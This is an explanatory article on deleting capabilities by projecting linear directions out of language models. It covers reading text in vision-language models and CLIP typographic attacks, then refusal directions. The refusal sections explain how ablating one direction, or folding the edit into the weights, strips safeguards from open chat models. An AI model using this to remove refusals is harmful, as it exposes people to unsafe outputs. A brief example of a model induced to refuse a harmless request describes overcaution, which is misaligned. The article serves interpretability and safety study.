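# How often whole capabilities of AI models collapse onto a few linear directions

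## What does it mean to delete a capability by deleting directions?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It turns each word or word fragment into a vector, an ordered list of several thousand numbers, and transforms that vector through a few dozen layers of arithmetic until it can produce a likely next word. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, have found that deleting a very small part of these vectors sometimes changes a model drastically. The best-known example is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), where removing one direction out of thousands largely stopped 13 open chat models from refusing harmful requests.

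Later work reports similar results for abilities. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, removed a few directions from models that take both images and text, and the models lost much of their ability to read signs and labels in photographs. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, removed two directions from one model and one from another, which reduced both models to guessing on simple logic problems.

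If many abilities each depended on only a few linear directions, a developer could remove a dangerous ability from a model before releasing it, and anyone who downloaded a model could remove its safeguards just as easily. It is still unclear how common such cases are, partly because "deleting a capability" can refer to different operations and be judged by different standards of success.

### The residual stream and its directions

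Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. In Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's open model, that vector has 4,096 numbers. Each of the model's 36 layers computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The stream does no processing itself. It carries information between layers, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it.

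An activation is the value of the stream at one layer and token position for one input. We can picture it as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. Every activation has a component along every direction, which is a number measuring how far the activation extends that way. Several directions span a subspace, which contains every arrow we can make by scaling and adding them. The rank of a subspace is the number of independent directions in it, so a flat sheet through the origin has rank 2 whether the surrounding space has three dimensions or 4,096.

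The individual coordinates of the vector have no special status, so researchers look for directions instead. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. They also point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many pieces of information therefore probably have to share directions, and deleting one may well damage another.

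The idea that a direction can carry meaning comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that many abstract concepts, such as sentiment, grammatical number or harmfulness, correspond to approximately linear directions in the residual stream. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a recent formal version: an activation equals a constant vector plus a sum of nearly perpendicular unit directions, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. If that is right, one can measure a concept by reading its coefficient and intervene on it by changing the coefficient. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that the hypothesis is a family of claims. A constant shift between two groups of activations, a property that a linear classifier can read off, and a decomposition into a sum of features are mathematically different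 objects, and evidence for one need not support another. A linear representation can also have more than one dimension. Models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, which require two. The hypothesis is also about concepts, so whether a skill such as arithmetic depends on a few directions is a separate empirical question.

### Projecting out

To delete a direction u from an activation h, one computes the component of h along u, multiplies u by that number, and subtracts the result from h. For several directions at once, one collects them as the columns of a matrix U, chosen so that the columns are perpendicular to each other and have length one. The operation is then

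h′ = h − UUᵀh

where Uᵀh lists the components of h along the chosen directions, and multiplying by U turns that list back into a vector. Researchers call this projecting out the subspace, or ablating it.

For example, let h = (3, 1, 2) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The component of h along u is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.56, 2.08, 0) from h leaves h′ = (1.44, −1.08, 2). The component of h′ along u is 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0, so repeating the operation would change nothing. The second coordinate has changed sign, and the third is unchanged because u's third coordinate is 0.

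Instead of setting the component to zero, Kean and Boix-Adsera set it to its average value on neutral text. They use h′ = μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ), where μ is the average activation and I is the identity matrix. If μ = (2, 2, 1) in the example above, its component along u is 2.8. The edit therefore moves the component of h from 2.6 to 2.8 and gives h′ = (3.12, 1.16, 2), a far smaller change than setting it to zero. Both versions destroy the same information, because the component no longer depends on the input afterwards. But the model may never produce a value of zero on ordinary text, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual activation and not from the missing information. Deletion can also be partial. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) uses h′ = h − λUUᵀh and varies λ between 0 and 1. When λ is below 1, the operation only shrinks the component, and in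 principle a later layer could scale it back up.

Researchers also apply the operation in different places, so two studies that both "delete a direction" may differ considerably in how severe the edit is. Arditi and colleagues project out their direction at every layer and token position, so the model can never represent it. Steinberg and Gal do so at all token positions, but only in one layer or a short run of layers. Kean and Boix-Adsera edit a single layer. After a single-layer edit, a later layer can write along the deleted direction again if the relevant information has reached it by another path.

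### Doing the same thing to the weights

The edit described so far happens while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues prove that changing the model's weights once and saving them can have exactly the same effect as a deletion at every layer.

The proof is short. Suppose the stream holds the vector x, and some part of a layer now adds Wt to it, where t is that part's internal result and W is the weight matrix that writes the result into the stream. Projecting out u from the sum gives

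(I − uuᵀ)(x + Wt) = (I − uuᵀ)x + (W − uuᵀW)t

If every earlier contribution has already lost its component along u, then x has none either, and the first term is x. The result is x + W′t, where W′ = W − uuᵀW. Replacing W with W′ beforehand therefore gives the same result as removing the stream's component along u after each addition. In the three-dimensional example, if W had a single column (3, 1, 2), the edited column would be (1.44, −1.08, 2), and the layer could not write anything along u for any value of t.

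The argument works only if the same direction u is removed from everything that writes to the stream: the table of starting vectors for the tokens, any separate vectors for token positions, the output matrices of both parts of each layer (attention, which moves information between positions, and feed-forward, which works on each position separately), and any constants they add. Editing the matrices can't exactly reproduce a deletion at layer 17 alone, because removing u from every matrix up to layer 17 would also change the inputs to the first sixteen layers.

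Because of this equivalence, the edited model is an ordinary file of the same size that needs no special software to run and no training to make. The edit also removes very little from the file. Each matrix loses one dimension of its output, and the parts of the model that produce t keep all their parameters.

### Finding the directions

Both of the basic methods start from two groups of inputs that differ in the property of interest.

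The simpler method is difference in means, which averages the model's activations within each group at some layer and token position and subtracts one average from the other. If the first group gives (4, 1) and (6, 3) and the second gives (1, 1) and (1, 3), the averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0), and the direction is (1, 0). The second coordinate cancels because it varies in the same way in both groups. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, obtained one candidate for each layer and each token position after the instruction, and kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation data. The inputs need not come in pairs, as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) notes, but they do need to be balanced, because any other systematic difference between the groups, such as length or topic, also ends up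 in the direction. For a concept with just two values, the research group EleutherAI showed mathematically that neutralising this one direction is both necessary and sufficient to erase what is linearly readable about the concept, though concepts with more values need more directions.

Difference in means yields a single direction, while principal component analysis (PCA) can yield several. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The vectors are usually differences between paired examples. Steinberg and Gal took photographs that contain text, made a copy of each with the text painted out, ran the model on both, and subtracted the copy's activation from the original's. The subtraction should largely remove whatever the two pictures share, such as the street, the light or the people. They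 applied PCA to the differences from 315 photographs and used the top one to ten components as the columns of U.

Standard PCA can miss the shift that the pairs have in common, because it first subtracts the average from the data, and when the data are differences, that average is the difference in means. Suppose two pairs have differences (5, 2) and (5, −2). Both have a large shift along the first coordinate. Subtracting the average, (5, 0), leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), so PCA returns the second coordinate as the top direction, perpendicular to the common shift. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes this centred form, which finds how the differences vary around their average. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* describes a form that first flips the sign of each difference at random, which brings the average close to zero,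 so subtracting it no longer removes the common shift. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) leaves the differences uncentred and shows that the top component then approaches the difference in means when the common shift is large compared with the spread around it. In every version the sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, which matters when adding the direction to an activation but not when deleting it, since u and −u span the same line.

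The two methods often give similar results. *Geometric Evolution Maps* compares difference in means with PCA on paired differences in 102 combinations of concept and model, with the layer held fixed, and scores how well each direction detects its concept on new data. On a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect, difference in means scored 0.007 higher at one choice of layer and 0.005 higher at another. The lead was consistent across all six models but too small to matter for most purposes. The comparison measured only detection, and later layers don't necessarily use a direction that detects a concept well.

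PCA has a similar weakness, because it ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, not by what depends on that variation. Kean and Boix-Adsera therefore start from high-variance directions and adjust U step by step until removing everything outside the subspace changes the model's outputs on logic problems as little as possible. This takes more computation, but it ties the subspace directly to performance on a task.

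### Concepts, capabilities and dispositions

The things that researchers try to delete in this way fall into three kinds, and the literature often runs them together.

A concept is a property of the input or output, such as the language of a text, that takes one of a few values. Punglia and colleagues use maths problems in eleven languages and ask which directions distinguish the languages. The natural way to check for a concept is with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the model's activations.

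A capability is something a model can do, such as reading the text on a shop sign in a photograph. We measure it by the model's accuracy on a task.

A disposition is something a model tends to do, such as refusing harmful requests, as distinct from something it is able to do. A chat model that declines to explain how to pick a lock may still have the information needed to explain it. Deleting the model's refusal direction makes that information easier to get and removes none of it.

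Dispositions are plausibly easier to delete than capabilities. Whether to refuse is close to a yes-or-no decision, which a single value can represent. To multiply two numbers, a model has to represent the digits of the operands and the product, and it is much less obvious that a few values could do that. The refusal result, however solid, is therefore weak evidence about arithmetic.

A loss of disposition can also look like a loss of capability. Kean and Boix-Adsera asked their models to answer logic problems with "1" for valid and "2" for invalid, and they used the same format for many of their comparison tasks, including a two-option version of MMLU, a set of exam questions on academic subjects. When they deleted the logic subspace found at the last layer they examined in Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the exam questions fell to 0%, but it was unaffected when the answers were labelled "A" and "B".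 The model still had the knowledge but could no longer answer with those two digits. The 0% score also suggests this, because a model that had lost the knowledge but still picked one of the two options would be right about half the time.

### The tests

A claim that a capability depends on a few directions can mean several things, and six tests separate them. Few studies run all six.

In the most basic sense, deleting a capability means that projecting out a subspace lowers accuracy to about what guessing would give. Chance is 50% with two options, 25% with four and roughly zero when the model has to write out a number, so raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare. Kean and Boix-Adsera put accuracy on a common scale by computing (accuracy − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance). Their deletion took accuracy on logic problems, where chance is 50%, from 99% to 51%, which leaves about 2% of the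 original margin over guessing. A fall from 90% to 60% on four-option questions leaves about 54%. If accuracy reaches chance and the model still gives answers in the right form, then the model relied on something in the subspace at the point where it was removed. The subspace may only carry information the capability needs, while the rest of the computation happens elsewhere.

A sufficiency test instead keeps the component inside the subspace and deletes everything else, with h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ). Kean and Boix-Adsera found that two directions out of 4,096 at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B preserve almost all of the model's accuracy on their logic problems. So the later layers need almost nothing else from layer 22 to answer. However, the earlier layers could use the full width of the residual stream, and they may already have worked out the answer by layer 22. Any two-option question must eventually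 reduce to a single quantity, the model's preference for one answer over the other, and the rank that suffices in these experiments does shrink with depth. A small sufficient subspace is therefore much less remarkable late in a model than early on. Sufficiency and removal tests can also give different results. If a model holds the same information in two places, either copy is sufficient, so deleting only one has no effect.

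The deletion should also leave other skills intact. Damaging the whole model would also reduce its logic performance to chance, so researchers test the edited model on tasks that should not need the deleted ability. Steinberg and Gal used counting, spatial reasoning and general questions about images. Kean and Boix-Adsera used word recall, exam questions, multiplication and a test of resisting distraction, among others. They also measured how far the model's next-word probabilities shifted on ordinary encyclopaedia text, a measure that can detect damage too slight to change any answer. These checks only cover the skills they test, and Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that deleting text reading might harm others, such as understanding charts. The comparison tasks should also use the same answer format as the target task, or a lost ability to answer in that format will look like loss of the skill.

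A rank-matched control repeats the experiment with an equal number of random directions, to test whether any deletion of the same size would have had the same effect. If activations have 4,096 numbers, a complete set of 4,096 perpendicular directions divides an activation's squared length among its members. A random choice favours none of them, so each direction holds 1/4,096 on average, and ten hold 10/4,096, or 0.24%. Punglia and colleagues tested random subspaces in Qwen2.5-7B, whose vectors have 3,584 numbers. They took the difference between the activations for the same problem in two languages and found that random subspaces of rank 10, 20 and 100 captured 0.28%, 0.56% and 2.76% of its squared length, close to the expected shares.

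Deleting a quarter of one per cent of a model's dimensions should have little effect, so there are two broad explanations when deleting ten chosen directions reduces a skill to chance. The later layers may depend on those directions in particular, or the directions may simply have high variance. Activations vary much more along a few directions than along the rest, so deleting those few could disrupt many things besides the skill. Comparing with random directions can't separate these explanations, because random directions almost never have high variance. Punglia and colleagues therefore add a stricter control, the directions of highest variance, computed without any information about language. In one model, R1-Distill-7B, the language subspace (ten directions built from the average activation for each language) looks extraordinary compared with random directions but ordinary compared with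 this control. It captured 24.0% of the difference between translations, while ten high-variance directions captured 26.5%.

The random control is still worth running, because some results fail even that test. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) showed models pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They then projected out a fitted subspace at the image positions and counted how many answers switched from what the picture showed to what the model expected. In three models of the LLaVA family, 34 to 42% of the correct answers switched, against almost none for random subspaces of equal rank. In Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google, the result would have looked like a success without the control, but the random subspace switched more answers than the fitted one.

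A control can match the procedure used to find the directions as well as the rank. Steinberg and Gal painted over parts of their photographs that contained no text, using the same number, size and shape of patches, and ran the same analysis on those pairs. Deleting the resulting directions lowered reading accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, compared with 69.6 for the directions found by painting over text. This rules out the possibility that the method merely picks up traces of the painting. The text directions might still support other capabilities too, which the sparing test checks.

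Testing on new data helps show whether directions belong to a skill or only to the dataset used to find them. Kean and Boix-Adsera fitted their subspace on logic problems in ordinary English, then tested it on unfamiliar phrasings and on problems with invented words. Deleting the subspace reduced accuracy to chance there too. Steinberg and Gal tested directions from everyday photographs on two other reading benchmarks, and the largest drop at any layer ranged from 4 to 72 points, depending on the model and the benchmark. This variation suggests that the directions capture part of what reading involves, and more of it in some models than in others. Choosing the worst layer for each benchmark also makes the drops somewhat larger than they would be with a layer fixed in advance. Even perfect transfer would show only that the directions matter for the kinds of data tested.

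The most important test for safety is whether the deletion survives further training. The other five tests describe the model as it stands after the edit, while this one measures what happens when someone trains the edited model on examples of the missing skill, which anyone who holds the weights can do. The skill may well return, because the edited matrix W′ differs from W only in what it writes along the deleted directions. The computation that feeds it may be intact, and training might only have to send the result along a different route. Experimenters can check this by giving the same training to a similar model that never had the skill. If the edited model recovers the skill with far fewer examples than the other model needs to learn it, the deletion only blocked the skill. If it recovers no faster, that is good evidence of erasure, at least against the training method and amount of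 data tried. A different method or more data might still restore the skill.

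## Can a model lose the ability to read text in images?

Steinberg and Gal report that deleting a few directions from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, removes most of its ability to read signs and labels but leaves its ability to count, reason about space and answer general questions about photographs almost unchanged. Their results for four other models are messier, and studies of individual model parts suggest that some of the parts used for reading are also used for other tasks.

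All five are vision-language models. A separate network, the image encoder, cuts a picture into small patches and turns them into vectors. These enter the language model's residual stream at their own token positions, and the model processes them together with the words of the user's question. To answer a question about a shop sign, the language model has to move information from a few patches to the position where it produces the answer.

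### What the deletion did

Steinberg and Gal tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL (2, 4 and 8 billion parameters), Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, and InternVL3.5-4B. Their photographs came from EgoTextVQA, a collection of first-person pictures with questions about signs, labels and screens. They found the directions with one set of photographs and measured accuracy on another.

The largest drops in accuracy from editing a single layer were 75.3 percentage points in InternVL (layer 2), 69.6 in Qwen3-VL-4B (layer 18), 62.4 in Qwen3-VL-2B (layer 26) and 44.3 in Phi-4 (layer 8). In Qwen3-VL-8B, deleting five components at layer 17 reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 42.3%. Random guessing would score close to zero on such questions, so the model kept much of its ability to read text.

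The directions also affected reading in other kinds of pictures, but the size of the effect varied widely between models. On OCRBench, which includes irregular and artistic lettering, InternVL lost 69.0 points and Phi-4 lost 4.0. On InfoVQA, which asks about infographics, Qwen3-VL-2B lost 72.0 points and Qwen3-VL-4B lost 22.0. The most sensitive layer also varied with the kind of picture, so reading does not all pass through a single layer. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the most sensitive layer was layer 18 of 36 for photographs, layer 30 for OCRBench and layer 4 for infographics.

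The table gives some of the results for two models, in percentage points. The side effects are measured on CountBench (counting), EmbSpatial (spatial relations) and RealWorldQA (general questions about photographs).

| Model and layers edited | Components deleted per layer | Reading | Counting | Spatial | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, 17–19 | 5 | −56.2 | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, 16–20 | 3 | −76.3 | +6.9 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
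| Qwen3-VL-4B, 18 | 5 | −72.7 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −13.0 |
| InternVL, 2 | 1 | −68.0 | −9.7 | −44.2 | −22.0 |
| InternVL, 2 | 5 | −54.6 | −49.7 | −65.2 | −58.0 |
| InternVL, 19–22 | 5 | −73.2 | −0.5 | −3.7 | +1.0 |

In InternVL, deleting one direction at layer 2 lowered the spatial score from 69.2% to 25.0%, and deleting five lowered it to 4.0%. With five deleted, the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to most questions. The other models fell in between. Counting improved by 4.3 points in Phi-4 and 5.6 in Qwen3-VL-2B, but on each of the other two tests Phi-4 lost about 13 points and Qwen3-VL-2B lost 6. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 14 points on general questions under the same edit that had slightly helped the 4-billion-parameter version.

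### Does the claim hold up?

Steinberg and Gal describe the reading signal as remarkably low-dimensional, because the top component at layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B explains 72.9% of the variance in activation differences between original photographs and copies with the text painted out. That percentage does not measure the component's share of reading ability. Deleting that component at layer 17 lowered reading accuracy by 32.0 points, deleting five lowered it by 53.6, and deleting ten by 54.6. A direction can explain most of the change in activations when text appears and still carry only part of what the model needs to identify the word. The presence of text is a single fact about a picture and could produce a large, uniform shift in activations, while telling thousands of words apart takes more dimensions.

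The most quoted numbers also come from different settings. The 69.6-point drop comes from editing layer 18 alone, and deleting five components there also lowered general question answering by 13 points. The mild side effects that Steinberg and Gal highlight come from editing layers 17 to 19, which lowered reading by 56.2 points. But editing layers 16 to 20 lowered reading by 76.3 points with only small losses in other abilities, so the central claim about Qwen3-VL-4B still holds.

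The result holds up, with some reservations. Steinberg and Gal chose the best of 14 settings using the same benchmarks on which they reported the result, which tends to overstate how well that setting works. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Deleting one component in each of layers 16 to 20 reduced reading by 86.1 points, more than deleting three did. Editing layers 17 to 19 did less damage than editing layer 18 alone. With five components deleted at layer 19, one table gives a counting gain of 4.8 points and another gives 0.2. Steinberg and Gal attribute the counting gains to text competing with other visual information for space in the residual stream, but with discrepancies this large, it is safer to conclude only that counting did not get worse.

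The experiments had no rank-matched control with random directions, though the control that painted over blank areas partly serves the same purpose. A more serious gap is that they had no comparison with the directions of highest variance. This matters most for InternVL, where the damage from a single direction at layer 2 was so broad that all of the model's vision may have depended on that direction.

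### Attention heads that read

Other researchers have looked for the reading ability in the attention part of each layer, which consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to every position it can draw on, then copies information mainly from the positions with the highest weights.

In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) rendered long texts as images, hid a passkey or a sentence in them, and asked the model to repeat it. An attention head scored a point whenever the model produced a correct token while the head's highest weight was on an image patch showing that part of the answer. They named the top scorers OCR heads, after optical character recognition. Disabling the top 20 in Qwen2-VL-7B lowered its score on questions about scanned documents from 76.3 to 59.7, and on multi-page documents from 69.1 to 47.7.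 Disabling 20 random heads left the scores at 75.1 and 67.7. Disabling the OCR heads lowered scores on questions about passages supplied as ordinary text by only one or two points.

Baek and colleagues concluded that OCR heads are distinct from retrieval heads, which copy relevant words out of a long text prompt. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *From Retrieval to Recognition*. They had models transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas, and ranked the heads by how often each attended to the character being written. They also ranked the heads on a text-only copying task. In Qwen2-VL-2B, which has 336 heads, the top-20 lists for transcription and copying shared 13 heads for running text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas, compared with about one expected by chance.

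Disabling heads confirmed the connection. Disabling the top 20 reading heads for running text cut the model's recall on the text-only task from 0.91 to 0.36, and disabling the top 20 copying heads raised its error rate in transcribing images from 0.11 to 0.62. Neither change hurt the model's ability to recognise whether an object is in a picture more than disabling random heads from the same layers did, so these heads aren't just important for vision in general. In the newer Qwen3-VL-2B, disabling the top 20 reading heads didn't impair text copying. Disabling 27 did, but the effect was strong only for the heads that read tables and formulas and slight for those that read running text.

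The disagreement is partly about how to describe the results. Baek and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads on either list, and got 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B. If the two lists were equally long, about half the heads on each would be shared, too many to call the machinery separate. For InternVL2-8B the figure was 0.133, or roughly a quarter of each list. The results on text-only tasks do conflict, however. The models differ in size, and exact copying is a harder test than answering a question, where a model can sometimes rely on what it already knows. It seems most likely that reading uses a general copying mechanism, to a degree that varies between models.

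Steinberg and Gal deleted their directions at every token position, including those of typed text, but all three of their comparison tests were about pictures. If reading text in images and copying text from the prompt share heads, the deleted directions might also carry copied words, and the edit might have damaged copying, which nobody checked. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) gives a further hint that reading shares heads with other tasks. Disabling the top 10% of OCR heads destroyed performance on its reading task, but when the prompt asked which animal was in a cartoon frame, the two highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-VL-2B shifted their attention weight from the subtitle to the mouse.

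Disabling attention heads also impairs reading less than removing directions does, at least in Qwen3-VL-4B. Steinberg and Gal disabled the 93 heads, out of 720, that most favoured text regions over background, and reading fell by only 8.2 points. One plausible reason is that many heads can supply the same information, so the remaining heads still provide it when some are disabled. Projecting a direction out of the residual stream removes what every earlier head has written along it.

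### Earlier attempts with CLIP

The idea of removing a model's ability to read is older than these studies. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. It classifies a picture by finding the label whose vector is closest. CLIP also learned to read text in images during training, which made it easy to fool. If an apple has a paper label reading "iPad" stuck to it, CLIP tends to classify the apple as an iPad. Researchers call this a typographic attack, and most work on removing reading from CLIP is meant to prevent it.

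Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, trained two projections of CLIP's final 512-dimensional image and text vectors. The first kept the ability to read and discarded the rest. It worked best with 64 dimensions and scored 64.6% on a benchmark of cropped photographs of words, compared with 69.4% for the full vector. The second was meant to forget spelling. It reduced accuracy at matching a picture of a word to the right one of about 20,000 words from 76.3% to 1.4%, and accuracy at ordinary image classification from 56.7% to 50.4%. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels attached, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%.

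That is close to a complete removal with moderate side effects, but it isn't low-rank, because the forgetting projection discarded 256 of the 512 dimensions. Materzyńska and colleagues weren't looking for the smallest deletion that would work, so discarding fewer might have been enough. Still, the 64 dimensions that were enough for reading are many more than the handful of components in Steinberg and Gal's study. The two results are compatible, because lowering a model's accuracy on questions about signs may require removing much less than erasing all spelling information from a vector.

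Later work on CLIP has mostly targeted attention heads. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) disabled between 8 and 29 heads, 4.5 to 10.1% of the total, in five sizes of the model. They blocked only what these heads send to the class token, whose vector summarises the image. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point. They also tested reading directly by having the models pick the right word from a short list. Accuracy on this test fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for the smallest model and from 74.8% to 54.5% for the largest, so much of the ability to read remained.

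*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find reading heads without labelled images. Suppressing these heads raised average accuracy across five models on the same 180 misleading photographs from 45.6% to 82.4%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by one point. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced the loss on clean images to 0.2 points, but accuracy on the misleading photographs also improved less. Both methods are good defences, but a model that names the apple correctly may still be able to read the label, so resistance to the attack is weak evidence that the model has lost the ability to read.

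An edit to the class token might not help a vision-language model either. Hufe and colleagues point out that models such as LLaVA also pass the vectors for individual patches to the language model, and these vectors can contain information about text in the image.

### Why reading separates better in some models

Steinberg and Gal attribute the differences between their models to how each one feeds the picture to its language model. Phi-4 and InternVL insert all visual information at the input. Qwen3-VL uses DeepStack, which takes features from three depths of the image encoder and adds one set at each of the language model's first three layers. On this account, Phi-4 and InternVL have to process text immediately, in layers where the same vectors still carry everything else about the picture, so a deletion there damages vision as a whole. In Qwen3-VL, the early layers are still combining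 features, and text becomes usable only around the middle of the network, where the directions that carry it carry little else.

The part about early layers is plausible. In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched Qwen2-VL-72B for units that respond more to written words than to scrambled words, faces or objects, and set them to zero. When they zeroed 6.89% of the units in the language model's feed-forward layers, the model's score at telling real words from invented ones fell below a human dyslexia threshold, without a significant loss on visual puzzles. Zeroing random units from the same layers reduced performance on both tasks. Zeroing word-selective units in the image encoder, or in the component that connects it to the language model, reduced performance more on the puzzles than on reading. Nearly 7% of the units is far more than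 a few directions, but the results suggest that reading is easier to isolate once visual information is inside the language model.

The design of the input explains less. All three Qwen3-VL models use DeepStack, but only the 4-billion version lost reading while keeping its other abilities. DeepStack also finishes adding features by the third layer, which doesn't explain why the model would not process text until layer 16. In the last row of the table, deleting five components in each of layers 19 to 22 of InternVL lowered its reading score by 73.2 points and affected almost nothing else. This result is the hardest to reconcile with Steinberg and Gal's view that reading in InternVL is closely tied to general vision. They treat those layers as a control, but if the figure is right, reading is as separable in InternVL as in Qwen3-VL-4B, only much deeper than they looked for it.

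The effect of deletion may therefore depend more on how far the model has processed the image by that point than on how the image enters the model. Phi-4 is a partial exception, since deleting three components at layer 16 or layer 28 lowered its reading score by less than 8 points, and none of the published settings removes most of its reading ability cleanly. The InternVL result comes from a single setting, and neighbouring settings affected reading much less, so it needs repeating on other photographs and reading benchmarks before it can distinguish between the two explanations.

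## Is refusal one direction or many?

Deleting a few directions cleanly removed the ability to read in some models but damaged most visual abilities in others. Results for refusal were much more uniform in 2024, when Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controlled it in each model they tested. Researchers have since found many other directions that control refusal, and they disagree about what the original result means.

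### The 2024 experiment

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful instructions, with and without its refusal direction. They checked the answers for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and used a separate classifier model to judge whether each answer was harmful. The unedited models refused almost everything. With the direction removed, refusals fell sharply and unsafe answers became common, so the models were not just leaving out the apology.

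In the reverse test, adding the direction to the models' activations on 100 harmless instructions made the models refuse those too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

The side effects of removal were small. In the largest model from each family, scores on exam questions, science questions and school maths problems changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods, where all five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. This is not very surprising, because TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, subjects on which chat models often come close to refusing.

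The experiment shows that at least one such direction exists in each model. Arditi and colleagues picked the most effective candidate, did not look for a second, and describe their work as an existence proof. They also leave open what the direction represents. It might be refusal itself, or something the model computes earlier, such as harm or danger.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used numerical optimisation to search for more refusal directions. Adding more of such a direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. Removing the directions they found lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less, on average, than removing the difference-in-means direction. Some of the damage in 2024 therefore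 probably came from other information in the difference-in-means direction.

They then searched for regions of refusal directions called cones. A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding non-negative amounts of several perpendicular directions. In two dimensions, it is a quarter of the plane. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, and tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect. This happened with fewer cone dimensions in small models, perhaps because their activations have fewer dimensions. Activations in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 have 1,536 dimensions, compared with 5,120 in the 14-billion version.

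Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, activations in later layers also became less aligned with the difference-in-means direction, because later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. The researchers therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer.

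Several refusal directions also passed this test. Each new direction had less effect than the last, but all had much more effect than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together suppressed refusal more than removing one, and removing four or more suppressed it more than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers brought no such gain.

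Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for several directions. They optimized every direction towards the same target answers, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Such a search can also find directions that change the model's behavior when disturbed but play little part in its normal operation. To check for this, they looked for text that lowers an activation's alignment with one of the independent directions when added to a harmful prompt. They found such text, and the model complied 36% of the time when it was added. But they had also selected the text for producing compliance, so the experiment can't show that the lower alignment caused the compliance.

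### How one decision can have many directions

A model can have many refusal directions even when it makes only one decision. Suppose, for example, that activations have three coordinates and the model refuses whenever their sum exceeds 2.5. Harmful requests produce (1, 1, 1) and harmless ones produce (0, 0, 0).

Deleting the first coordinate of a harmful request's activation leaves (0, 1, 1), which sums to 2, so the model complies. Deleting either of the other coordinates works equally well, and so does deleting a mixture such as (0.6, 0.8, 0), which leaves (0.16, −0.12, 1), with a sum of 1.04. Adding 3 to any coordinate of a harmless request makes the model refuse. The toy model therefore has a three-dimensional cone of refusal directions. The region is a cone rather than a full subspace because opposite signs cancel. For example, moving along (1, −1, 0) raises one coordinate and lowers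 another by the same amount, so the sum doesn't change.

Yet the decision depends only on the sum. The difference in means is (1, 1, 1), the direction in which the sum grows fastest. Deleting it reduces the sum to zero, so deleting other directions as well would have no further effect. Many directions therefore control refusal, even though deleting this one is enough to disable it.

The example also reproduces the gain from removing several directions together. A request that produces (2, 1, 1) still triggers refusal after the second coordinate is removed, because the remaining sum is 3, but not after the third is removed too. Wollschläger and colleagues' results therefore fit a model in which several signals contribute to one decision. They fit less well with several complete mechanisms that can each trigger refusal alone, because removing one would leave the others working.

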